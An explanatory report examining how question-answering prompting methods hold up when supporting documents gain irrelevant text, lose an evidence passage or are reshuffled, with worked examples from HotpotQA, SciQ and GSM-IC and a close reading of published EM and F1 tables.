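# How robust are question-answering prompts to irrelevant context and shuffled evidence?

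## What is being tested, and how is it scored?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question from what it learned in training or from documents in its prompt, the text it receives as input. People often supply documents when the facts are recent, specialised or private. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds the documents in a collection that best match the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

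Search programs rank passages by how well they match the question, so a model usually receives some passages that are on topic but unhelpful alongside the useful ones, in an order that may not suit the subject. Researchers test a system's robustness by asking it questions with known answers, then altering the documents in a controlled way and asking the same questions again. A system is robust to an alteration if its answers stay correct. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) says that an ideal model should, among other things, answer correctly from the original documents and still do so after irrelevant text is added.

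A robustness test measures a prompting pipeline, the whole procedure that turns a question and its documents into an answer. The language model is only one part of that procedure, and two pipelines built on the same model can answer the same question differently.

### From question to answer

*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to questions in the HotpotQA dataset. The question lists nine cast members of the musical *Hairspray* and asks for the middle name of the actress who appeared alongside them.

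Two passages in the supporting documents, the text supplied with the question, are the evidence needed to answer it. One describes the 2002 cast album and names the nine performers in the question and a tenth, Kerry Butler. The other is a short biography that opens with her full name, Kerry Marie Butler. A reader compares the lists, finds that Butler is missing from the question, looks up her middle name and answers "Marie". The album passage also includes Marissa Jaret Winokur's middle name, so a careless reader could answer "Jaret", even though the question already lists Winokur among the nine.

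The pipeline first assembles the prompt, usually from an instruction, a few worked examples, the documents and the question. For questions with documents, the template in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the paragraphs first, then the question, then the phrase "Let us think step by step".

The model then generates its output one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so a second run on the same prompt may produce different text. Many pipelines use this variation by collecting several outputs. In one output for the *Hairspray* example, the model picks Butler from the cast list and answers "Marie". In another, it identifies Winokur as the lead and extracts "Jaret" from her name.

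The pipeline must then select one answer. In this example, three of five outputs end in "Jaret" and two in "Marie", so a majority vote gives the wrong name. Conditional Front-Door Prompting (CFD-Prompting), the method Zhao and colleagues propose, ranks the two answers differently and returns "Marie". They chose the example to illustrate their method, so it shows that a majority vote can fail in this way but not how often it does.

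The remaining step is to extract the answer from the surrounding prose, since a scoring program needs "Marie" and not a paragraph about Broadway. Zhao and colleagues take the text directly after the words "answer is". Li and colleagues tell the model to put its answer inside the LaTeX command for a boxed formula, then extract the contents. If the model reaches "Marie" but leaves out the expected phrase, the extraction rule finds nothing.

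Prompting methods differ in which part of the pipeline they change. These are the ones that both papers compare:

- Answer-only prompting shows the model a few example questions with their answers and no reasoning; the papers' tables label it ICL, for in-context learning.
- Chain-of-thought prompting (CoT) has the model write out reasoning steps before it answers.
- Self-consistency (CoT-SC) samples many chains of thought and takes the most common answer, as in the vote above.
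- Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares the model's word probabilities with and without the documents and favours the words that the documents make more likely.
- Causal prompting methods sample several chains of thought and weight their answers by an estimated causal effect, with the aim of discounting the model's built-in leanings.

The causal methods include DeCoT, Causal Prompting (CP), CFD-Prompting and ACPS. ACPS, from Li and colleagues, replaces full chains of thought with terse sketches. Zhao and colleagues also run chain-of-thought prompting without documents as a control, because altering documents that the model never sees cannot change its answers.

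### The datasets

*Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) introduces SciQ, a set of 13,679 school-science questions. Crowd workers picked paragraphs from science textbooks and wrote questions that the paragraphs answer. One training question asks for the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay, and its passage states that this is alpha decay. The main version offers four options and withholds the passage, because the passage would make the choice trivial. A direct-answer version, with 884 test questions, supplies the passage and drops the options. The instructions limited answers to three words, which matters for scoring.

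For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs at a time and had them write questions that need both, as the *Hairspray* question does. The dataset has about 113,000 questions. In its distractor setting, the two evidence paragraphs are mixed with eight others, which were found by using the question as a search query and so share its vocabulary. These eight are distractors in the sense used here, meaning text that does not help to answer the question but may draw a model to a wrong answer. The 2018 baseline system had a lower F1 score (defined below) with all ten paragraphs than with only the two evidence paragraphs, 58.3 compared with 63.6.

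*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset of about 25,000 questions that take two to four steps to answer. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs and is built by chaining simple questions together, so that each later step needs an earlier answer. To answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", a reader must first identify Sam Nujoma as the first president and then find his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses the dataset, scoring models on all 2,417 answerable questions in the development set.

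Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because models could often answer HotpotQA questions without connecting the two paragraphs. One of their examples asks about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A reader should first identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut, but the supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip that step and still be right. Adding a paragraph about a second satirical novelist would block this shortcut without removing any evidence. Some of the answers that a model loses when irrelevant text is added may therefore have been right only by luck.

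### Four ways to alter the documents

Suppose the *Hairspray* prompt holds ten passages, with the album and the biography among them.

Injection adds irrelevant text and leaves all the evidence where it was. The added text might be a paragraph about rainfall or a biography of Marissa Jaret Winokur. The biography is probably more misleading because it repeats the tempting wrong name, but a reader who works through the cast list will reach "Marie" in either case. In their robustness test on SciQ, Zhao and colleagues inject irrelevant content amounting to 10% of the total.

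Replacement swaps a passage for irrelevant text, and its effect depends on which passage it removes. Replacing one of the eight distractors does no harm and might even help. Replacing the Butler biography removes "Marie" from the documents, so no prompting method can find it there. Replacing the album passage leaves "Marie" in the documents but removes the cast list that connects it to the question, so the model can only guess from any mention of *Hairspray* in the biography. Replacing one of the ten passages at random removes one of the two evidence passages one time in five.

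Of the four operations, only replacement can make the *Hairspray* question unanswerable from its documents. A model might still know Butler's middle name from its training data, but a correct answer would then not show how well it uses the documents. For every MuSiQue question, Trivedi and colleagues made a twin whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps, and the right response to the twin is to recognise that the documents are insufficient. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* similarly proposes that, when a prompt holds only irrelevant text, an ideal model answers if it already knows the fact and otherwise may reply "unanswerable". A standard scoring script gives that reply zero, so the score can fall after replacement even when the pipeline responded sensibly.

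You can't tell from the names of the published tests whether text was added or replaced. Zhao and colleagues made SciQ-Injected by adding text, while Li and colleagues made HotpotQA-Inj by replacing "one evidence item per record" with unrelated content. It is unclear from their description whether the replaced item is always one of the two evidence paragraphs or can be any of the ten. If it can be any of the ten, only about a fifth of the altered questions have lost something they need, rather than all of them.

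Sentence shuffling reorders the sentences within the supporting text, while passage shuffling reorders whole passages and keeps each one intact. Zhao and colleagues shuffle half of the supporting sentences in SciQ, and Li and colleagues reorder the evidence items in HotpotQA. Neither kind of shuffling should matter for the *Hairspray* question, because the biography gives Butler's full name in one sentence, the album passage gives the cast in one list, and a reader can read the two in either order.

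We would generally expect answers to survive injection and shuffling because every sentence of the evidence is still in the prompt. The expectation is stronger for passage shuffling on HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues already shuffle the ten paragraphs before a model sees them, so shuffling them again replaces one arbitrary order with another, and average scores should barely change.

Shuffling sentences is more likely to damage the evidence, because some sentences depend on the ones around them. Yang and colleagues give an example question whose answer is the rock band Malfunkshun. The first sentence of the relevant paragraph names *Return to Olympus* as Malfunkshun's only album. The second says that "it" came out after "the band" had broken up and its lead singer, Andrew Wood, had died. The third says that Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam compiled the songs. If the three sentences are reversed,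 "the band" follows a mention of Pearl Jam, so Wood appears to have been Pearl Jam's singer. The question depends on the link between Wood and Malfunkshun, which is now hard to recover even though no words have been removed.

Shuffling sentences also makes sequences of events hard to follow. The companion paragraph says that Wood died days before the scheduled release of another album, "Apple". Its last sentence says the album finally appeared "a few months later". If that sentence were moved to the top, a reader would no longer know which album it meant or which event "later" referred to.

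How often this happens depends on the texts. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) hand-labelled 192 questions from *SQuAD*, their widely used set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. They found that 13.6% required a reader to resolve a reference such as "they" or to combine several sentences in some other way. SciQ probably has less of this, because when Welbl and colleagues chose its textbook paragraphs, their filter penalized sentences that open with a pronoun or a connective such as "Nonetheless". Some of these sentences remain. One training passage explains which way global winds would blow without the Coriolis effect and continues, "But Coriolis makes them blow northeast to southwest". Shuffling can separate "them" from the winds it refers to. But the question asks what phenomenon is responsible, and both sentences name the Coriolis effect, so it should still be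 answerable.

### Exact match and F1

Both robustness tests use exact match (EM) and F1, which compare the extracted answer with a reference answer from the dataset. Rajpurkar and colleagues used these measures for SQuAD, and later datasets also use them.

The scoring program normalises both strings before comparing them, so that trivial differences, such as the one between "The bolts." and "bolts", do not count. HotpotQA's script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, lowercases the text, strips punctuation, deletes the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. The *squad* module in the AllenNLP software library, which reuses functions from the official SQuAD script, documents the same steps.

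Exact match gives a question 1 if the normalised strings are equal and 0 if they are not. Over $N$ questions with predictions $p_i$ and references $r_i$,

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{norm}(p_i) = \text{norm}(r_i)\right]$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the fraction of the predicted words that appear in the reference, and recall is the fraction of the reference words that appear in the prediction. If the two answers have $c$ words in common, counting repeats, and contain $|p|$ and $|r|$ words in all, then

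$$P = \frac{c}{|p|}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{|r|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. If no words match, the script sets F1 to zero.

If the reference answer is "bolts" and a pipeline returns "exploding bolts", EM is 0 because the strings differ. Precision is 1/2 because one of the two predicted words is in the reference, and recall is 1 because the only reference word is in the prediction. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Trivedi and colleagues mention a milder mismatch, "Barack Obama" against "President Barack Obama", for which F1 is 0.8.

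In the *Hairspray* example, "Marie" scores 1 on both measures and "Jaret" scores 0 on both. A pipeline that identifies the right actress but returns "Kerry Marie Butler" gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.5, because only one of its three words is in the reference. It is debatable whether that answer deserves half marks, and the metrics have other similar weaknesses.

When a dataset has several reference answers per question, as SQuAD does, the scoring script compares the prediction with each and keeps the highest score. HotpotQA's script uses one reference per question and gives no partial credit on yes/no questions, so "yes, both" against a reference of "yes" scores 0 instead of 0.67. A question with no prediction scores 0 but still counts in $N$.

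A paper's reported F1 is the average of the F1 scores for individual questions. Robustness tests compare average F1 or EM on the original documents with the same measure on the altered ones. The drop is the difference in percentage points, so a pipeline that scores 60 on the originals and 57 after injection has a drop of 3 points. On the 884 test questions of SciQ's direct-answer version, a 3-point drop in EM means a net loss of about 27 correct answers.

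## How much do scores fall when prompting methods are compared side by side?

The size of the fall depends on the test. On SciQ, adding irrelevant text or shuffling sentences lowered exact match by 0.5 to 7 points. On HotpotQA, replacing one item in the documents lowered it by 9 to 26 points, while reordering the items lowered it slightly for some methods and raised it substantially for others.

Each test runs eight prompting methods on a single model, and the method its paper proposes scores highest in every condition. The papers are not independent, since five of the eight authors are the same. Li and colleagues left CFD-Prompting out of their comparison, so neither paper tests the two proposed methods, CFD-Prompting and ACPS, against each other.

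### SciQ: text added, sentences shuffled

Zhao and colleagues used LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from 2024. In a ten-sentence passage, their 10% of irrelevant text would add roughly one sentence, and shuffling half the sentences could move up to five. They do not say where the irrelevant text came from or where in the passage they put it.

Exact match on SciQ, with drops in percentage points:

| Method | Original | Injected | Drop | Shuffled | Drop |
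|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only (ICL) | 24.10 | 18.33 | 5.77 | 19.46 | 4.64 |
| CoT without documents | 35.29 | 35.29 | 0.00 | 35.29 | 0.00 |
| CoT | 50.32 | 43.78 | 6.54 | 46.15 | 4.17 |
| CoT-SC | 60.86 | 56.74 | 4.12 | 58.59 | 2.27 |
| CAD | 52.60 | 51.47 | 1.13 | 48.98 | 3.62 |
| DeCoT | 62.18 | 61.60 | 0.58 | 61.53 | 0.65 |
| CP | 61.59 | 58.74 | 2.85 | 59.79 | 1.80 |
| CFD-Prompting | 63.12 | 62.29 | 0.83 | 62.17 | 0.95 |

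Injection lowered the score of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting the most, by 6.54 points. If the test set was the 884-question version of SciQ, that is a net loss of about 58 right answers, compared with about 36 for self-consistency. DeCoT and CFD-Prompting would each have lost between five and eight in either test.

CoT without documents is the control. Its prompt contains none of the altered text, so its zero drop is not evidence of robustness, but its score is a useful baseline. CoT scored 15 points higher with the original documents than with none. Injecting a small amount of irrelevant text removed 6.5 of those points, more than two-fifths of the benefit of having documents. Shuffling removed a little over a quarter.

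(The three identical figures in that row suggest that Zhao and colleagues ran the control once and copied the score across. Three separate runs with random sampling would have given a rough idea of how much scores move by chance.)

Zhao and colleagues conclude that CFD-Prompting is more reliable than DeCoT. It did score higher in every column, but it started 0.94 points ahead, and DeCoT had the smaller EM drop in both tests. The drops differ by only two or three questions in 884, which is too few to rank the methods. On F1 the order reverses:

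| Method | Original F1 | Injected | Drop | Shuffled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only (ICL) | 41.45 | 34.97 | 6.48 | 35.76 | 5.69 |
| CoT without documents | 48.48 | 48.48 | 0.00 | 48.48 | 0.00 |
| CoT | 67.52 | 60.32 | 7.20 | 62.14 | 5.38 |
| CoT-SC | 77.57 | 74.32 | 3.25 | 75.70 | 1.87 |
| CAD | 65.20 | 63.28 | 1.92 | 60.83 | 4.37 |
| DeCoT | 79.33 | 78.84 | 0.49 | 78.00 | 1.33 |
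| CP | 77.30 | 74.60 | 2.70 | 76.68 | 0.62 |
| CFD-Prompting | 79.65 | 79.39 | 0.26 | 78.90 | 0.75 |

In this comparison, CFD-Prompting's scores fall less than DeCoT's, and CP's fall least of all under shuffling. The safest conclusion is that DeCoT and CFD-Prompting both lost very little, and that the data can't show which is more robust.

The comparison with self-consistency (CoT-SC), a plain majority vote, is the best evidence in either paper that some causal methods are steadier. CoT-SC, CP, DeCoT and CFD-Prompting all started between 60.86 and 63.12 EM, so each had about the same number of correct answers to lose. After injection, CoT-SC lost 4.12 points and DeCoT lost 0.58, a difference of about 31 questions. But CP, also a causal method, lost 2.85 points, which is closer to CoT-SC's loss than to DeCoT's.

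Some of the apparent fragility of answer-only prompting on LLaMA-3 could come from problems with answer format. Its original EM of 24.10 is below the score for CoT with no documents, which is strange because the answer is in the passage provided. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same method scored 65.95 on the original SciQ, only a point behind CoT. LLaMA-3's F1 was 17 points higher than its EM, so it may often have given a roughly right answer in the wrong form.

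The seven methods that read the documents rank in the same order by EM in all three columns, so the alterations would not have affected a choice among them.

### HotpotQA: an item replaced, the order changed

Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo for their test, which replaces or reorders evidence items. They tested six of the methods above, plus ACPS and Sketch-of-Thought (SoT), which uses the same kind of terse sketches as ACPS but without the causal weighting. In these tables, a negative drop means that the score rose.

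| Method | Original EM | Item replaced | Drop | Items shuffled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only (ICL) | 46.00 | 31.05 | 14.95 | 52.89 | −6.89 |
| CoT | 40.54 | 31.35 | 9.19 | 52.77 | −12.23 |
| CoT-SC | 54.74 | 28.57 | 26.17 | 51.97 | 2.77 |
| SoT | 40.83 | 32.01 | 8.82 | 53.15 | −12.32 |
| CAD | 52.66 | 29.11 | 23.55 | 52.41 | 0.25 |
| DeCoT | 53.91 | 29.47 | 24.44 | 51.85 | 2.06 |
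| CP | 57.05 | 34.55 | 22.50 | 51.27 | 5.78 |
| ACPS | 61.31 | 37.68 | 23.63 | 60.20 | 1.11 |

| Method | Original F1 | Item replaced | Drop | Items shuffled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only (ICL) | 63.72 | 42.30 | 21.42 | 66.99 | −3.27 |
| CoT | 58.60 | 42.28 | 16.32 | 67.45 | −8.85 |
| CoT-SC | 69.03 | 40.18 | 28.85 | 66.31 | 2.72 |
| SoT | 59.04 | 43.85 | 15.19 | 66.55 | −7.51 |
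| CAD | 67.45 | 42.40 | 25.05 | 66.59 | 0.86 |
| DeCoT | 68.35 | 26.89 | 41.46 | 67.43 | 0.92 |
| CP | 72.51 | 47.97 | 24.54 | 67.87 | 4.64 |
| ACPS | 75.97 | 48.78 | 27.19 | 75.84 | 0.13 |

ACPS lost 23.63 points of EM after replacement, well over a third of its right answers. Li and colleagues call it robust because it still scored highest, but its lead over CP, the runner-up, narrowed from 4.26 points to 3.13. Self-consistency fell furthest on EM, from 14 points above CoT to almost 3 below it. DeCoT's 41-point fall in F1 is unreliable, because its F1 after replacement is lower than its EM, which correct scoring can't produce.

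The methods that held steady on SciQ did not hold steady on HotpotQA when an item was replaced. DeCoT lost 0.58 points of EM on SciQ-Injected and 24.44 on HotpotQA with a replaced item. CoT had the largest drop on SciQ-Injected, but among the six methods that appear in both papers, it had the smallest drop on HotpotQA with a replaced item.

The two tests use different models, questions and alterations, so their raw drops aren't comparable. The choice of dataset alone can make a large difference. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a text window containing the answer, then put irrelevant text in front of it until the context was eight times as long. EM fell from 57.5 to 30.5 on 200 HotpotQA questions, but only from 63.5 to 57.0 on 200 SQuAD questions, where the answer usually sits in one place. Some of this difference could come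 from the window's length. It was only 256 tokens (words or parts of words), so it may have cut off one of the two evidence paragraphs that a HotpotQA question needs.

### What can one replaced item do?

Li and colleagues do not say how many items each prompt contained or which ones they replaced, and the effect of a replacement depends on both.

HotpotQA prompts commonly include either all ten paragraphs or only the ones with evidence. *When History Lies* (2026) scores a small model on all 7,405 validation questions in each form. Replacement has very different effects in the two cases, and some arithmetic shows which case better fits the published drops.

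Let $a$ be the original score, $f$ the share of questions that lose evidence, and $g$ the score on those questions afterwards. If the remaining questions are unaffected, then

$$\text{drop} = f\,(a - g) \le f a.$$

Suppose the prompt holds ten paragraphs, two of them evidence, and the replaced one is picked at random. Then $f$ is 0.2. Even if ACPS got every question that lost evidence wrong, its score would fall by at most 0.2 × 61.31, or about 12 points, but it fell by 23.63. The other 11 points would have to come from questions where unrelated text replaced a distractor, which would require a drop of about 14 points on those questions. That is hard to believe, because the original distractors share the question's vocabulary and unrelated text should be easier to ignore.

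The losses for all eight methods exceed this ceiling. CoT and SoT exceed it by about a point or less, but CoT-SC lost 26.17 points against a ceiling of 10.9.

The ceiling is also generous, since models often answer correctly after losing part of the evidence. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, tested this on HotpotQA by giving a model the five passages that best matched the question, then replacing one with a passage that was on topic but did not support the answer. Where possible, the passage they removed was one that held evidence and that the model had cited. Counting near matches as correct, GPT-5.2 fell from 69% to 49% on 100 questions, losing 29% of its right answers. The much smaller Qwen-3 8B fell from 58.5% to 27% on 200 questions, losing 54%.

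If ACPS lost evidence at those rates, random replacement among ten paragraphs would lower its score by only 4 to 7 points. Replacing evidence in every question would lower it by 18 to 33 points, and the reported drop falls within that range.

One of Li and colleagues' examples also suggests this. The question asks which driver beat the man known for backflips off his car in the 2009 NASCAR Nationwide Series. The context has only three sentences, which state that Kyle Busch was champion, that he finished ahead of Carl Edwards and Brad Keselowski, and that Edwards does backflips. None of them is a distractor. Li and colleagues may have shortened the context to fit the page, but if their prompts looked like this, any replacement would remove evidence.

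Losing one sentence would not always remove the answer. Without the sentence about backflips, the documents don't show which driver the question means, but Busch is still the natural guess because he beat everyone. Without the sentence about the points gap, Busch is still named as champion. His name disappears from the documents only if the opening sentence is lost.

Jain and Vedam found similar redundancy in 51 questions where they could remove each of two evidence passages separately. Removing one passage lowered Qwen's F1 by about 20 points on average, and removing both lowered it by 49. Models can also answer from memory. Qwen answered 22% of questions correctly with no documents.

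Judging by the size of the drops, most or all of the altered HotpotQA questions probably lost evidence. Li and colleagues could settle this by publishing the altered prompts. If the questions did lose evidence, the test mostly measures what a pipeline does when the documents no longer contain what it needs. Jain and Vedam's results suggest that the unrelated text itself lowers scores little further, since deleting the passage left Qwen at 28.5% and GPT-5.2 at 48%, nearly the same as replacing it.

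A test of how irrelevant context affects answers must keep the supporting evidence unchanged. *AdaGATE* (2026), which compares ways of selecting evidence on HotpotQA, does this when it alters the pool of passages.

### Why would shuffling raise a score?

When Li and colleagues reordered the evidence, scores rose by 12.23 points with CoT, 12.32 with SoT, and 6.89 with answer-only prompting. A lucky order can help on a particular question, but HotpotQA's paragraphs are already in random order, so reordering them should barely change the average. If the prompts held only two or three items, reordering changed them even less, since a random shuffle of two items leaves them in the same order half the time.

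On the original documents, the seven methods other than ACPS score between 40.54 and 57.05 EM. After shuffling, three score higher and four lower, and all seven are between 51.27 and 53.15, even though some generate no reasoning and others use many sampled reasoning chains. Reordering alone hardly explains this convergence, so something else probably differed between the runs.

There are several candidates, and each covers only part of the pattern:

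- The two versions may contain different questions. Li and colleagues do not give the number of questions in either. An easier set would tend to lift every method, though, and CP lost nearly 6 points.
- The original runs of CoT and SoT may have lost right answers at the extraction step, for instance when the model left out the box around its answer. This would explain the rises but not the falls.
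- The shuffled runs may have used a prompt or setting that made the methods behave more alike. This fits the convergence best, but there is no direct evidence for it.

The worked examples in the prompt are not an obvious culprit, because Li and colleagues drew them from the original dataset for every version.

Differences in set-up can change these scores. Zhao and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on the original HotpotQA, and for the six methods that both papers include, the EM scores differ by 2.6 to 7.7 points. CAD scored 45.00 in one paper and 52.66 in the other. CoT beat answer-only prompting by 2.7 points in Zhao and colleagues' run but trailed it by 5.5 points in Li and colleagues' run. Neither paper gives a reason to prefer one set of figures.

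This also matters for the replacement test, because its drops are measured from the same original scores. If the shuffled scores are used as the baseline, CoT's loss from replacement grows from 9 points to 21. Answer-only prompting, CoT, CoT-SC, SoT, CAD, DeCoT and ACPS then all lose between 21.1 and 23.4 points, and CP is the only exception, with a loss of 16.7. The shuffled scores aren't proven to be the better baseline, but the apparent robustness of CoT and SoT under replacement depends entirely on their low original scores, as does most of the spread between methods. Similar losses are also what one would expect if replacement simply removed the evidence.

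ACPS has the highest score whichever column one uses. This supports a claim about its accuracy in this set-up, but is much weaker evidence that it withstands damaged documents better than other methods.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Much of the disagreement over which method won comes from the word "robust", which can mean at least three things here. It can mean the highest score on the altered documents, the smallest drop, or the smallest relative drop, which is the drop divided by the original score. Leaving out CoT without documents, the winners on EM are:

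| Test | Highest altered score | Smallest drop | Smallest relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, text injected | CFD-Prompting, 62.29 | DeCoT, 0.58 | DeCoT, 0.9% |
| SciQ, sentences shuffled | CFD-Prompting, 62.17 | DeCoT, 0.65 | DeCoT, 1.0% |
| HotpotQA, item replaced | ACPS, 37.68 | SoT, 8.82 | SoT, 21.6% |

The shuffled HotpotQA test is missing because a "smallest drop" has little meaning when three scores rose.

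Neither proposed method has the smallest drop in any row. Both papers use "robust" mainly to mean having the highest score after the input is altered, and their tables support their claims in that sense. A reader who takes the word to mean "least affected" would be misled.

Absolute and relative drops can also rank methods differently. After injection on SciQ, answer-only prompting lost fewer points than CoT (5.77 against 6.54) but a larger share of its original score (24% against 13%), because it started much lower. After replacement on HotpotQA, CP lost about a point less than ACPS but a slightly larger share of its original score (39.4% against 38.5%).

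A small drop from a low score is weak evidence of robustness. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) makes this point about GPT-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions. Irrelevant text hardly changed the model's score, which was only 3.8% to start with. *DRNOISE* (2026), which tests research agents given a misleading document, makes the same point about Qwen3-32B, which solved 13% of the tasks before the document was added. The extreme case is CoT without documents on SciQ, where the drop is zero but the EM is only 35.29.

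The score on altered input is usually the better guide for choosing a pipeline, provided the alteration resembles what the pipeline will encounter in use. The drop in score is more useful for finding out whether a method protects answers from the alteration, and it is easiest to interpret when the methods start from similar scores. They do in the four-way comparison on SciQ, but on HotpotQA the starting scores are 20 points apart and of doubtful reliability.

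### Newer models

LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo are both far behind current models. No later study appears to compare several prompting methods on 2026 models using documents that contain added irrelevant text or have been reordered. The closest studies each differ in an important way.

*DRNOISE* compares two complete pipelines on one recent model, GPT-5.4. ReAct, an agent that alternates reasoning with searches, solved 81.7% of tasks with clean sources and 15.7% when a misleading document was added. MiroFlow, which uses a different agent design, fell from 70.0% to 22.0%. MiroFlow therefore did better than ReAct only when the misleading document was present, a reversal that neither of the older papers shows between its leading methods. But that document supported a specific false answer, which is a harsher test than irrelevant text.

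Two studies tested whether an instruction in the prompt helps. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) told six older open models to use only context that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. When the context was true but about the wrong year, place or person, the instruction roughly halved how often models picked the wrong answer the context suggested, mostly because they declined to answer. Accuracy also fell, even when the correct context was present. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompting remedy with no remedy on models from 2025. With a random document added to MuSiQue questions, the remedy raised Qwen3-4B's score from 60.4 to 61.9. With a random document added across all eleven datasets in the study, the remedy slightly lowered the model's average, from 35.7 to 34.8.

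Other papers compare prompts, but not on irrelevant context or shuffled evidence. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several prompts by exact match when pieces of evidence contradict each other. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) compares prompting strategies on maths problems in Hindi and Malayalam, with the words of the question reordered. With step-by-step prompting in Hindi, reordering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 56.6% to 25.4% and that of the stronger GPT-OSS-20B from 84.0% to 73.6%. Reordering a question's words differs from shuffling documents, however, because every word of the question may be needed.

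Zhang and colleagues tested 2026 models with irrelevant text but did not compare prompting methods. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy barely changed on three benchmarks but fell by 5.9 points on the fourth, a set of short factual questions. Made-up words are probably easier to ignore than a sentence of real science in a science passage, and these questions came without supporting documents. Still, if irrelevant text lowers a current model's accuracy by only a point or two with a plain prompt, a more elaborate method can recover much less than the 6.5 points that CoT lost on LLaMA-3-8B.

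## Which irrelevant content does harm, and why?

A score on "injected" documents combines the effects of at least four variables: the amount of added text, how closely it relates to the question, whether it contains a plausible wrong answer, and where it appears. Zhao and colleagues report only the amount for SciQ, so we can't tell from CoT's 6.5-point drop which variable mattered.

Some experiments vary the content and the length of irrelevant text separately. In short prompts, text that suggests a wrong answer does most of the harm, and unrelated text usually does little. In prompts of many thousands of tokens, length can also lower accuracy, even when the added text is blank.

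### One irrelevant sentence in a maths problem

The best-known early test is GSM-IC, a dataset Shi, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, choosing ones that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They then added one irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question asks Jessica's age. The added sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

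They used templates to vary whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned a character from the problem (as in "Jeanne's neighbor"), and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. This produced 58,052 altered problems. They tested a sample of 4,000, mostly on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time.

The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most: CoT prompting solved 63.1% of problems when the sentence was on-topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic. Mentioning a character from the problem lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 68.3%, and including a number similar in size to those in the problem lowered it from 74.6% to 70.2%.

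In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. One method took the 10 months as the life of the soap and answered $960. CoT did not use the 10 but still gave a wrong answer, $96.

Besides CoT, Shi and colleagues tested three other prompting methods. Zero-shot CoT asks for step-by-step reasoning without giving a worked example. Least-to-most prompting has the model split the problem into smaller questions and solve them in turn. Program prompting has the model write a short Python program, which a computer then runs. They also combined each method with self-consistency, taking a majority vote over 20 outputs.

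| Method | Original problems (%) | Sentence added (%) | Drop | Sentence added, with "ignore" instruction (%) | Solved with every added sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 95.0 | 72.4 | 22.6 | 77.8 | 6 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 16.5 | 80.6 | 18 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 56.7 | 5 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 44.0 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 30.5 | 1 |
| CoT, majority vote | 96.0 | 88.1 | 7.9 | – | 30 |
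| Least-to-most, majority vote | 99.0 | 93.4 | 5.6 | – | 45 |
| Program, majority vote | 91.0 | 74.6 | 16.4 | – | 13 |
| Zero-shot CoT, majority vote | 76.0 | 64.3 | 11.7 | – | 1 |

The last column, which is for prompts without the instruction, is much stricter than the average because it counts a problem as solved only if the model solved it with every irrelevant sentence. With CoT, the model solved only 6 of the 100 problems by this measure. Voting helped a great deal. At least one of the 20 CoT outputs was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the model could usually find the answer but did not do so reliably.

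The instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" recovered about a quarter of CoT's loss and less of the loss for the other methods. Putting an irrelevant sentence into the worked example helped about as much, raising CoT to 76.8% and program prompting to 62.2%.

The drops probably overstate the damage, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that some method had already solved. This made the original scores unusually high. CoT scored 95% on these problems but only about 60% on a wider set of GSM8K problems. Even a harmless change would have turned some lucky solutions into failures. The comparison between on-topic and off-topic sentences avoids this problem, since both scores come from altered versions.

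Shi and colleagues also report that the model was more easily distracted when a CoT prompt had four worked examples than when it had one. They suggest that the model overfits, following the pattern of the examples too closely. School maths problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need, so extra examples might teach a model to use every number it sees.

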